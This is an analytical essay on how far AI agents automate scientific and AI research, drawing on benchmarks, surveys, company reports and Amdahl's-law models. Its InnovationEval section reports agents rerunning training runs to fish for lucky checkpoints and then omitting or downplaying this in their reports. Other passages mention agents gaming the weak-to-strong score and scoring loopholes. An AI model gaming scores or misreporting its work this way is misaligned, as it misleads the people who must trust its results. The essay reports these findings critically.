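They were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

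### InnovationEval: rediscovering a paper

InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, requires an agent to invent a method as well as test it. The first round, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), used a January 2026 paper as the target. That paper (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Standard methods use only the score of each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program, so the model can learn what went wrong.

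Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, and Epoch then compared each model's improvement with SDPO's.

Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and counted only improvements that the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods available to Sol, not from a new idea.

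Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best, so luck raised their scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described the new parts of their methods at length, although those parts did little. A person would have to check every result before using it, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent do the research.

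Epoch also tested agents that had, or seemed to have, prior knowledge of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released while Epoch was writing up its results, both showed signs of having learned SDPO in training. Astra scored highest of all the agents by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but dropped it after several experiments gave negative results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

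Owen and Bye conclude that execution, as well as ideas, remains a bottleneck. That is fair if execution includes getting an unfamiliar method to work. But giving up after a few bad results on a method that is known to work is also a failure of judgement, like those Kirgis and colleagues saw. Epoch's summary does not separate failures of execution from failures of judgement, and the test covers only one paper and a few attempts.

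### How both results can be right

A model beats experts on TasteVal, while models fall far behind a human paper on InnovationEval. Much of the difference comes from what counts as success. In TasteVal, an agent can beat the experts with any good combination of known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. About 72% of them combined published methods, 20% tuned one and 8% modified one.

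InnovationEval starts from a strong method, which easy combinations are less likely to improve, and requires agents to find something new. Other evidence suggests that agents are weakest at this. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined the 252 best solutions that AI agents produced across a range of machine-learning tasks. Three were new approaches, and 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring.

The human standards also differ. TasteVal compares a model with one expert who had the same computing budget and a few days, while InnovationEval compares it with a successful paper by eleven researchers. Epoch chose SDPO because it worked, and most research projects produce nothing as good. Some human experts would probably fail too if they had 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions. Without that comparison, 15% measures the distance from a good paper, not from a typical researcher.

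Feedback also affects how well agents do. TasteVal provides a quick and reliable score, as did the experiment in which Anthropic's agents reached 0.97. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of their tasks, so that models had to work out how to measure progress, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts Opus was compared with could still see the score. In LabBench's drug-discovery records, where there was no score, agents chose the next experiment poorly.

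In both tests, models also handled random variation badly. Fable 5.1 seldom checked whether an improvement was due to chance in TasteVal, and Fable 5 sought out lucky results in InnovationEval. TasteVal's hidden final score limits the harm, because a lucky result on the visible data often disappears on the hidden data. Ordinary research has no such safeguard unless someone adds one.

The results also come from models of different ages. TasteVal's best result comes from Opus 5.5, while InnovationEval's only clean results come from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the ability to design experiments really doubles every three months, a newer model might do noticeably better at InnovationEval, but to test this, Epoch would need a new paper that the model had not seen.

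Forecasts of AI progress depend on which test is the better guide. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better research taste speeds up AI development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at eight small, quickly scored tasks grows at the same rate as skill at frontier research. They add that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. InnovationEval is so far the most direct test of whether agents have new ideas.

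## What scientists and AI companies report about their own work

Benchmarks such as TasteVal, on which Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than experts, measure what an agent can do in a controlled test, not which tasks working researchers give to AI. Evidence about those tasks comes from surveys, chat records and AI companies' accounts of their own staff. Firms that sell AI produced most of this evidence, and much of it consists of people's estimates of their own work.

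### The survey of 637 scientists

In *AI in Science*, published in September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT research group FutureTech studied how scientists use AI. They matched three sources to one list of scientific tasks: a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK, about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, and an inventory of roughly 2,700 specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures.

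The conversations and the inventory show that scientists use language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They use specialised models to make predictions in their own field and to generate or classify data. These uses overlap little, so counting chatbot use alone would miss tools like GNoME.

Nearly half of the surveyed scientists use AI every day. On average, they estimate it saves them almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. According to Hall, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

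These answers support the "ideas first" view, but less strongly than they appear to. Most of the scientists did not report a growing backlog. Those who did may have thought of the extra hypotheses themselves, since saving seven hours a week on coding and writing leaves more time to do so. Funding cuts or a broken instrument would also lengthen the backlog. Codreanu told Gamble that the team had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If most are weak, laboratories lose little by leaving them untested.

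Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, or over an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours. Most of them probably still save time overall, although "more than a quarter" could mean nearly all of the saved time.

Nearly a quarter of all the scientists surveyed said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, so for many of the 44% the new bottleneck must be some other late step. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was about a third. Researchers in health and life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking, which for them can mean a laboratory test. Robots don't yet help much with that work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments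 researchers can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may over-represent people who already use AI a lot. With 637 answers, chance alone could move the 44% figure by about four points either way. Biased recruitment could move it further, and a larger sample would not fix that. The conversations have a similar limitation because they all come from Gemini, which leaves out scientists who prefer Claude or ChatGPT.

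Google also has a commercial interest in the results, because a finding that scientists save seven hours a week helps advertise Gemini. The findings on checking and backlogs are less flattering, which makes them somewhat more believable, but Google still chose the questions and wrote up the answers.

### A pull towards safer questions

About half of the scientists said that AI encourages them to choose safer, more incremental projects. But most also said it had given them more access to ideas from other disciplines and had made research in their field more ambitious. Both can be true, because a model can help a scientist find a useful method from another field and also make the most obvious next project quick to finish.

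Publication records agree with the survey's finding on safer projects, and they don't depend on scientists' views of their own choices. The study of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who used AI published more, but on a narrower range of topics. It first appeared as a preprint by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), another version of Bao and colleagues' survey in which scientists rated AI hypotheses about their own papers, includes an analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. That analysis found that after ChatGPT's release, far fewer papers claimed that something had no effect, and the range of ideas shrank.

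The timing does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, since many other things changed in science after 2022. The two analyses are also not fully independent, because the sociologist James Evans of the University of Chicago worked on both. Still, survey answers and publication records have different flaws, so their agreement is some evidence of an effect. If the effect is real, AI influences which problems scientists study, even though scientists still choose them.

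### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

Chat records show more directly how scientists divide the work of coming up with ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

Scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. So AI contributes to problem choice mostly at the early stage, when its suggestions are easy to ignore.

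On average, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and more often when the request needed more expertise. This is a rough measure of how often scientists correct the model, and it is probably too low, because a scientist may fix a mistake by hand without prompting the model again, or discover it only weeks later in the laboratory.

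OpenAI employs two of the three researchers and pays the third as a contractor. Their paper also reports that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that the figure comes from 250 people who imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI. The figure is a forecast and doesn't show that AI has sped up any discovery.

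### OpenAI: three agent-workdays for every human one

AI companies are an unusual case, because their researchers get new models early and do nearly all their experiments on computers. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, an account of how agents had changed work in its own research organisation. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

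Before June, the organisation's agents ran for less total time than its staff worked. By mid-August, it was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher who keeps four agents running for six hours uses 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays of eight hours each.

The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends six hours on an approach that fails adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in six hours. A large part of the total also probably comes from the heaviest users. The median researcher's agents use more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while those of the top tenth use more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown substantially, so the agents may not be the only cause.

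OpenAI then sorted the agents' output into the six phases of AI research on Epoch AI's list: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating findings. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, their output had grown in every phase, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

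That share is a poor measure of influence over decisions. OpenAI counted tokens, the chunks of text that a model produces, and a plan takes far fewer of them than the code that carries it out. If an agent suggested in one sentence that a team drop a project, then wrote 10,000 lines of code for its replacement, almost all of its output would count as building. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, "judge which ideas and results to pursue", and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. Counting how many of those decisions began with an agent's suggestion would measure agents' influence better than the token share does.

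People also intervene while agents are working. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If vague tasks get the most intervention and are also the hardest to score, the true rate is higher.

Later accounts made some of these findings sound stronger. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now did much of that work. OpenAI had written that attendance had fallen for several teams and that only one had stopped its sessions. OpenAI also repeated the 3.1 figure in a business essay, *The work now within reach*, which describes how subscriptions and usage-based pricing let customers spend more as they find more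 value. Customers could easily mistake the figure, which measures running time, for a measure of productivity.

### Anthropic's ladder: execute, design, choose

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) ranks the company's work by how much judgement it needs. New employees carry out tasks that somebody else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced employees are given a goal and design the approach themselves, for example to find out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on, such as what a team should build next quarter. On the same scale, Anthropic finds Claude strongest at executing tasks and weakest at choosing problems.

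Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. At each new release, Anthropic also asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so nobody should expect real training runs to become 52 times as fast.

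Anthropic's evidence on how well Claude designs an approach comes partly from its experiment with nine research agents on weak-to-strong supervision, which people had set up with a fixed score. The company also reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded without needing correction on 76% of its staff's most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and it may miss a fix that breaks something later.

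Anthropic tested Claude's judgement against choices its researchers had made. In records of researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026, it found 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful path before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's actual choice.

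Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures do not show that the models generally choose better than researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also won 20% of those, the researchers would have to have chosen badly in over two-thirds of their decisions for it to beat them more often than not.

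Another weakness of the scoring is that the judge was given the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to guess the outcome of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. Si and colleagues found that expert reviewers overrated AI ideas when they had to make the same kind of guess. The judge may also favor suggestions from other copies of Claude. The 20% result shows that it doesn't always do so, but doesn't rule out a smaller bias. Carrying out both suggestions from the same starting point and comparing the results would avoid these problems.

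The test also leaves out the highest level of research work, which is choosing the problem. The researcher had already done that, and the model only had to pick the next step in the investigation. The improvement from 51% to 64% is therefore evidence that Claude is getting better at designing an approach, but it is little evidence that Claude could decide what a team should work on next quarter.

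Anthropic argues that this may matter less than it seems, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But its own account shows that people slow the work elsewhere too. Staff now produce code faster than colleagues can review it. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

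Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review takes a quarter of the time on a project and cannot go faster, the project can go at most four times as fast, even if everything else takes no time.

Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 research employees estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation group METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The seven hours a week reported in the Google survey may be an overestimate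 for the same reason.

### Google: most of the code, no clear acceleration

Google's figures show that AI can write most of a company's new code without clearly speeding up its research. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI wrote 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by 2026, with human developers reviewing it. AI agents and developers together also completed a complex move of existing software to a new system six times faster than a year earlier.

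AI can write 100% of the code while people still do part of the job. An engineer can describe a change, have the model write it, and reject the first two attempts. The engineer has still decided what the code should do and when it was good enough.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of its newest models, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end. It finds that some parts of that work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

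The fast migration doesn't conflict with this finding, because speeding up one task speeds up the whole process only if that task was limiting its pace. The two sources also had different audiences. The migration figure comes from Google's own announcement, where an impressive example helps the company, while a large speed-up in a safety report would count as a risk.

### The order of delegation in the two groups

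At the AI companies, the order is fairly clear. Agents first took over writing code, then running and monitoring experiments, and are now designing more of the approach once someone has set the goal. People still choose the goals and judge the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe roughly this pattern, and Google's findings are consistent with it, though each company measured its own work by its own method.

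Scientists outside these companies also began by using language models for coding and analysis. But they can't hand over most of their bench work to AI, so their proposals accumulate while waiting to be tested. This makes AI look further ahead on ideas in their fields than at OpenAI or Anthropic, even though scientists still usually write the specific research question themselves.

Companies that run their experiments on computers can have a backlog of ideas, just as physical laboratories can. Anthropic reports an explosion of new ideas, tools and initiatives among its staff, far more than it has the capacity to pursue. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Making experiments easier to run does not remove the need to choose among them, because a company that can run ten times as many may also think of a hundred times as many.

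The two groups differ partly because the studies measured different things. Codreanu and colleagues asked scientists what was holding them back, while OpenAI counted tokens and Google counted new code. A scientist who has AI write all her analysis code but waits three months for cell cultures would say in a survey that experiments are the bottleneck. If OpenAI classified her agent's output, she would appear to have delegated mostly execution. A proper comparison would require asking both groups the same questions, such as who proposed the last project they started, who carried it out, and who decided that the result was right.

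## Why the order differs between fields

A biologist who waits months for cell cultures and a programmer at OpenAI may use the same language model, but they have given it different parts of their work. The individual cases divide similarly. The table shows who did each stage, and how well, as of late 2026.

| Case | Problem choice | Candidate generation | Execution | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
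| Materials: GNoME and A-Lab | People | AI, in huge numbers, with few compounds shown to be both new and useful | Robots, with people loading and repairing them | AI reads the X-ray patterns, people settle disputes about novelty |
| Biomedical hypotheses: Co-Scientist and Robin | People, though Robin chose the mechanism | AI, with some hits in small tests | People | Cell tests, which people or AI analyse |
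| Biomedical experiments: OpenAI and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5, which beat the best published recipe | Robots, with people handling reagents | Automatic measurement of yield and cost |
| Clinical trials: rentosertib | People chose the disease, software the target | Software and chemists, faster than usual | Doctors and patients, at the usual pace | Early trial promising, phase 3 under way |
| Mathematical proofs: the Riemann hypothesis | People | Mostly Claude, after a key idea from Alpöge | Claude | Lean, in about a day, with people vetting the statement |
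| Alignment: weak-to-strong supervision | People | Agents, far ahead of two researchers | Agents | Automatic score, with people removing the cheats |
| Machine learning without a score: two unpublished questions | People | Agents, with ideas close to the human authors' | Agents, with almost no help | Human reviewers, who rejected both papers |

In all seven cases, people chose the main question and AI supplied many or most of the candidates. The fields differ more in whether a machine can run the test and whether anything other than an expert can judge the result.

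### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The leading explanation is that AI advances fastest where checking is easy, exact and hard to game. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

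Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the quality of the answer, and the checker can rank answers instead of just passing or failing them.

A Lean proof has the first four. In the weak-to-strong research, agents could rank methods by score and test many at once, but a training run took up to two hours and some agents raised the score without finding a better method. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will need 320 patients and more than a year to produce one result. AI's share of the work is largest in mathematics, smaller in the weak-to-strong research and smallest in drug development.

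Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of developments up to June 2026. They found AI strongest on structured tasks with an external check and much weaker on tasks that need novelty or scientific judgement. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers can document success only where they can recognise it. If an agent were excellent at choosing biological questions, current benchmarks would probably not show it.

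### Ranking the checks

The resources a check requires and its resistance to cheating are separate qualities. Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true, and by whether a system can pass without being right. Their ranking has eight levels, with proof assistants at the top and a model's own judgement at the bottom. The table follows their order for five kinds of check and adds clinical trials, which have no level of their own.

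| Check | Time for one verdict | What a pass establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Seconds to hours | The conclusion follows from the formal statement | The statement may not match the question |
| Executable test | Seconds to hours | The program or method reaches a score | Agents can exploit flaws in the test |
| Laboratory measurement | Hours to months | A sample behaved a certain way | The instrument may not separate two explanations |
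| Clinical trial | Months to years | A drug helped patients like those in the trial | A small trial may mistake chance for benefit |
| Expert opinion | Hours to weeks | Specialists find the result sound and worth having | Experts disagree, and overrate untested ideas |
| Another model's opinion | Seconds | The result looks right to a similar system | The two models may share blind spots |

Whether executable tests should rank above laboratory measurements is debatable. Agents cheated on the weak-to-strong score. A-Lab's programs could not fake a powder's X-ray pattern, but they did misread it. Ding and colleagues favour executable tests partly because they are closer to automatic, which is as much a matter of convenience as of reliability.

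Ranking the six checks by cost gives a different order from ranking them by how hard they are to fool. Another model's opinion costs almost nothing and is the easiest to fool, while a large randomised trial is very hard to fool and by far the most expensive. Only the proof assistant is both cheap and very hard to fool, and AI has gone furthest in mathematics.

Review by a second model, the lowest level of verification, is weak even when that model is a good one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had models check answers to a range of reasoning problems and found a strong correlation between how accurately they solved a type of problem and how accurately they checked it. Such review is therefore likely to be least reliable on the problems that are hardest for models, which include most open research questions.

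One project can also need several kinds of check. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that directs telescopes. Follow-up observations test whether it pointed them at the right part of the sky, but nothing tests its explanation of the light the telescopes recorded. Ding and colleagues warn that a well-checked claim can make a poorly checked one next to it seem more credible than it should. In the CRISPR-like enzyme system that Claude found, the DNA repeats are easy to confirm, but nobody knows what the system does.

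### How a cheap check helps twice

A quick check lets researchers filter out a model's wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. With an automatic check, a researcher can run 300 attempts, keep whatever passes, and have a 95% chance of at least one right answer. If each check took a month of laboratory work, 300 checks in a row would take 25 years. With no reliable check, the researcher would have about three right answers among 297 wrong ones and no reliable way to identify them.

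Developers can also use the same check to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and developers adjust it to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Ding and colleagues describe theorem-proving systems that use the proof assistant both to discard bad steps during a search and to supply the reward during training. A model can learn from thousands of failed proofs in the time a chemist needs to make and test one pellet.

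This works only if someone has written a good checker. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for building checkers, notes that most real-world tasks come without one, and that training on a flawed checker teaches a model to exploit the flaw. Good checkers are hard to write partly because task descriptions leave things out. For example, an agent that handles refunds should ask for confirmation before paying, but that rule may appear only in the company's policy. A-Lab's team had a similar problem when its programs tested whether a target fitted the X-ray data but not whether known compounds fitted it too.

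Wei adds that guess-and-check methods such as AlphaEvolve suit open problems in particular because they only have to solve the problem at hand. Fitting a test too closely and failing elsewhere, usually a concern for developers, does not matter in that case. The weak-to-strong agents, however, needed methods that would work on other models, which helps explain why a high score on two small models did not guarantee a gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

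Cornelio and colleagues doubt that the approach used in mathematics will transfer to the natural sciences. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after its developers translated about a million problems into Lean for training. Physics has no agreed set of axioms to use for such a translation, because its theories of gravity and quantum mechanics are inconsistent with each other. Even with agreed axioms, a proof could show only that a prediction follows from a theory, and somebody would still have to test the prediction against measurements.

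People can make a field's results easier to check. Wei notes that programmers can write test cases in advance and then check any number of solutions quickly. Mathematicians similarly spent years building Mathlib before AI could prove much. Laboratory tests can also become cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

### Is it the check or the computer?

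Fields where results are easy to check also tend to do their work on computers, so AI may do well in mathematics and programming only because they need no physical work. Two cases suggest that having a clear measure matters more, at least when robots can repeat one procedure thousands of times. Work on the two unpublished machine-learning questions ran entirely on computers, but there was no agreed score, and reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The protein recipes needed real chemicals but had a clear measure, and GPT-5 beat the best published result. These cases involved different models and tasks, so they cannot settle the question.

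Agents can fail even when their ideas are easy to check. InnovationEval gave agents a measurable goal and thousands of hours of computing, and they still failed to invent a method as good as the published one. An agent can use a score to recognize a poor idea, but it must still come up with a better one.

Quick checking is not strictly necessary either. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded even though working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. It learned from shapes that laboratories had worked out over decades, so it fits the explanation only if these recorded answers count as a quick check.

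### Rival explanations

The amount of available data more easily explains AlphaFold's success. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes three conditions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has set out for problems that suit AI: too many possible answers to try them all, a clear objective to train towards, and enough data or a way to simulate it. Scarce data would then explain why AI struggles with rare diseases or unusual materials.

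But data was scarce in formal mathematics too, since people had written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language. Because Lean makes proofs easy to check, developers were able to make up much of the shortage by having models translate problems into Lean and then training on the proofs it accepted. Large amounts of text do not guarantee success either. Biology has an enormous literature, and agents still choose its experiments poorly.

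Another explanation is tacit skill, the know-how that people learn on the job and rarely write down. Bisht and colleagues give examples from research on solid battery materials. Some standard recipes regularly leave unwanted by-products that the published instructions do not mention, and some conductivity readings depend on the shape of the sample. Tacit skill helps explain why A-Lab needed people to regrind some failed samples. It does not explain the failures on the two machine-learning questions, where the agents handled almost all the engineering and then drew poor conclusions.

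Part of the gap in tacit skill may also close without better robots. Google DeepMind reports that scientists now write some of their methods into "skills", often plain text files that an agent can follow. However, these files leave out what a chemist knows but can't put into words.

Bisht and colleagues also blame the published literature, which seldom records failures or how scientists came to abandon a bad idea. They cite simulated discovery tasks in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed signs that they should drop a hypothesis. This is consistent with the agents treating inconclusive results as findings, and with the models hardly ever predicting "no effect" in the survey of scientists rating AI hypotheses.

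The lack of published failures may explain why models are weak at judging evidence, but it doesn't explain the difference between fields. Mathematicians rarely publish their failed proofs, so the mathematical literature omits failures at least as thoroughly as the chemical literature, yet AI has done best in mathematics. A proof assistant lets a model produce its own failed proofs and learn from them.

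The last candidate explanation is that models propose similar ideas. Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and Bisht and colleagues argue that this pushes models towards consensus. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, the answers had similar meanings. But Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models proposed hypotheses as varied as those of human authors. Developers also train proof-writing models in much the same way, so similarity cannot easily account for success in one field and failure in another.

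Easy checking explains more of the table than any of these factors, but the cases cannot rule out a simpler cause. Some of the lead in mathematics and programming may come from where AI companies spent their money. These companies employ many mathematicians and programmers and can test their models on mathematics and code without building a laboratory. Easy checking is probably one reason they spent money on those fields.

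### How much a faster stage speeds up the whole

If the stages of a project follow one another, the overall gain from speeding some of them up is

overall speed-up = 1 / (sum of each stage's time share ÷ that stage's speed-up)

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applied to its code reviews, limits how much a project speeds up when AI accelerates only one stage. Suppose ideation takes 15% of a laboratory project's time, execution 60% and judging results 25%. If AI makes ideation ten times faster, the project takes 0.15/10 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.865 of its old time, so it is about 1.16 times as fast. Even if ideation took no time, the project would be only about 1.18 times as fast.

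If robots make execution three times faster instead, the project takes 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.60 of its old time, a speed-up of about 1.67. Both changes together cut the time to 0.465 of the original, a speed-up of about 2.15. Judging results would then take more than half of the remaining time and become the bottleneck.

Those shares are only an illustration. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports real ones from a survey of 31 doctoral students in computer systems, who spent about 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. If AI did both jobs instantly, their research would go about 1.7 times as fast. The students were at one American university and estimated their own time, so the figure is rough.

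Some evidence also suggests that gains disappear between stages. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 software developers in 1,255 teams. Developers who used AI wrote more code, but their companies did not measurably deliver software faster.

The formula assumes that each stage waits for the one before it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, points out that real projects run some tasks side by side and depend on when people and equipment are free. If a review meeting is on Friday, finishing a design on Tuesday instead of Thursday doesn't make the review happen any sooner.

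A laboratory that works "three times faster" may be processing more samples in the same time or finishing each experiment sooner. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) explains that robots gain mainly by running many samples at once and working around the clock, not by doing each step more quickly. Ten times as many incubators can grow ten times as many cell cultures, but each culture takes as long as before. This helps when a team has hundreds of independent samples to test, and much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

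### When better ideas mean fewer tests

The formula also assumes a fixed number of tests, so it understates the value of good ideas. In the 2026 chapter by Agrawal and colleagues, a scientist tests candidates until one works. If each has a probability γ of working, the expected number of tests is 1/γ, so raising γ from 10% to 20% cuts the expected number from ten to five.

In the laboratory example, if AI makes ideas ten times faster and twice as likely to work, execution and judging take half as long because the team runs half as many tests. The project takes 0.015 + 0.30 + 0.125 = 0.44 of its old time, a speed-up of about 2.27. That is more than the team gained from fast ideas and fast robots together. But if the ideas come ten times faster and are half as likely to work, and the team tests them in the same way, the project takes 1.715 times as long as before. Whether "ideas first" speeds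 up science therefore depends mostly on the quality of the ideas, which Si and colleagues found hard to judge in advance.

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models research as a prioritised search. A predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success, and the scientist tests them from most to least promising, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's chance is too small to justify the cost. If a success is worth 50 times the cost of a test, any candidate with at least a 2% chance is worth testing.

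If each of 100 candidates has a 3% chance of working, a scientist would need about 32 tests on average. If a better model can pick out ten candidates with a 30% chance each and rule out the rest, the average falls to about three.

Better predictions can also increase the demand for tests. If all 100 candidates had a 1% chance of success, none would be worth testing. If a model then found ten with a 10% chance, the scientist would start a search that takes six or seven tests on average. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) similarly conclude in *Superhuman Science* that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. A laboratory's growing backlog is therefore not proof that AI's ideas are bad, because it may contain projects that were not worth trying before.

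The 2023 paper also compares testing candidates one at a time with testing many at once. A scientist testing one at a time can stop as soon as something works, but this is tedious when tests are slow, so laboratories with slow tests tend to run many in parallel. Testing one at a time suits quick tests and benefits most from faster testing. The paper suggests that society could gain a lot from policies that move science towards fast tests in sequence, such as through self-driving laboratories. It warns that the gains from AI may not appear without substantial investment in testing.

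The basic model leaves out much of what makes discovery difficult. It assumes that tests never pass bad candidates, that all successes are equally valuable, and that the scientist already knows which set of candidates to search. A-Lab's disputed compounds and drugs that pass phase 1 and then fail show how much the first assumption matters. The last assumption leaves out how scientists choose problems.

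### Scarce tests, poor questions or weak links

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* argues that validation is the bottleneck, because agents have made ideas and candidate solutions plentiful and fairly cheap to produce, while refuting them remains slow and expensive in most fields. It recommends that governments fund more experimental facilities, open existing ones to researchers with predictions to test, and speed up work on automated laboratories. Tomašev and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, warn that without such changes automated ideation will only move the backlog to laboratory testing.

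The company sells AI tools for science and is investing in automated laboratories, so its recommendations suit its business. It also writes in its essay that most scientists already had enough ideas before agents and struggled to know which to pursue, which complicates its argument. If so, better selection would be a more valuable advance than agents that only add ideas. In the search models, even well-chosen candidates need a laboratory to test them, which supports the company on one point.

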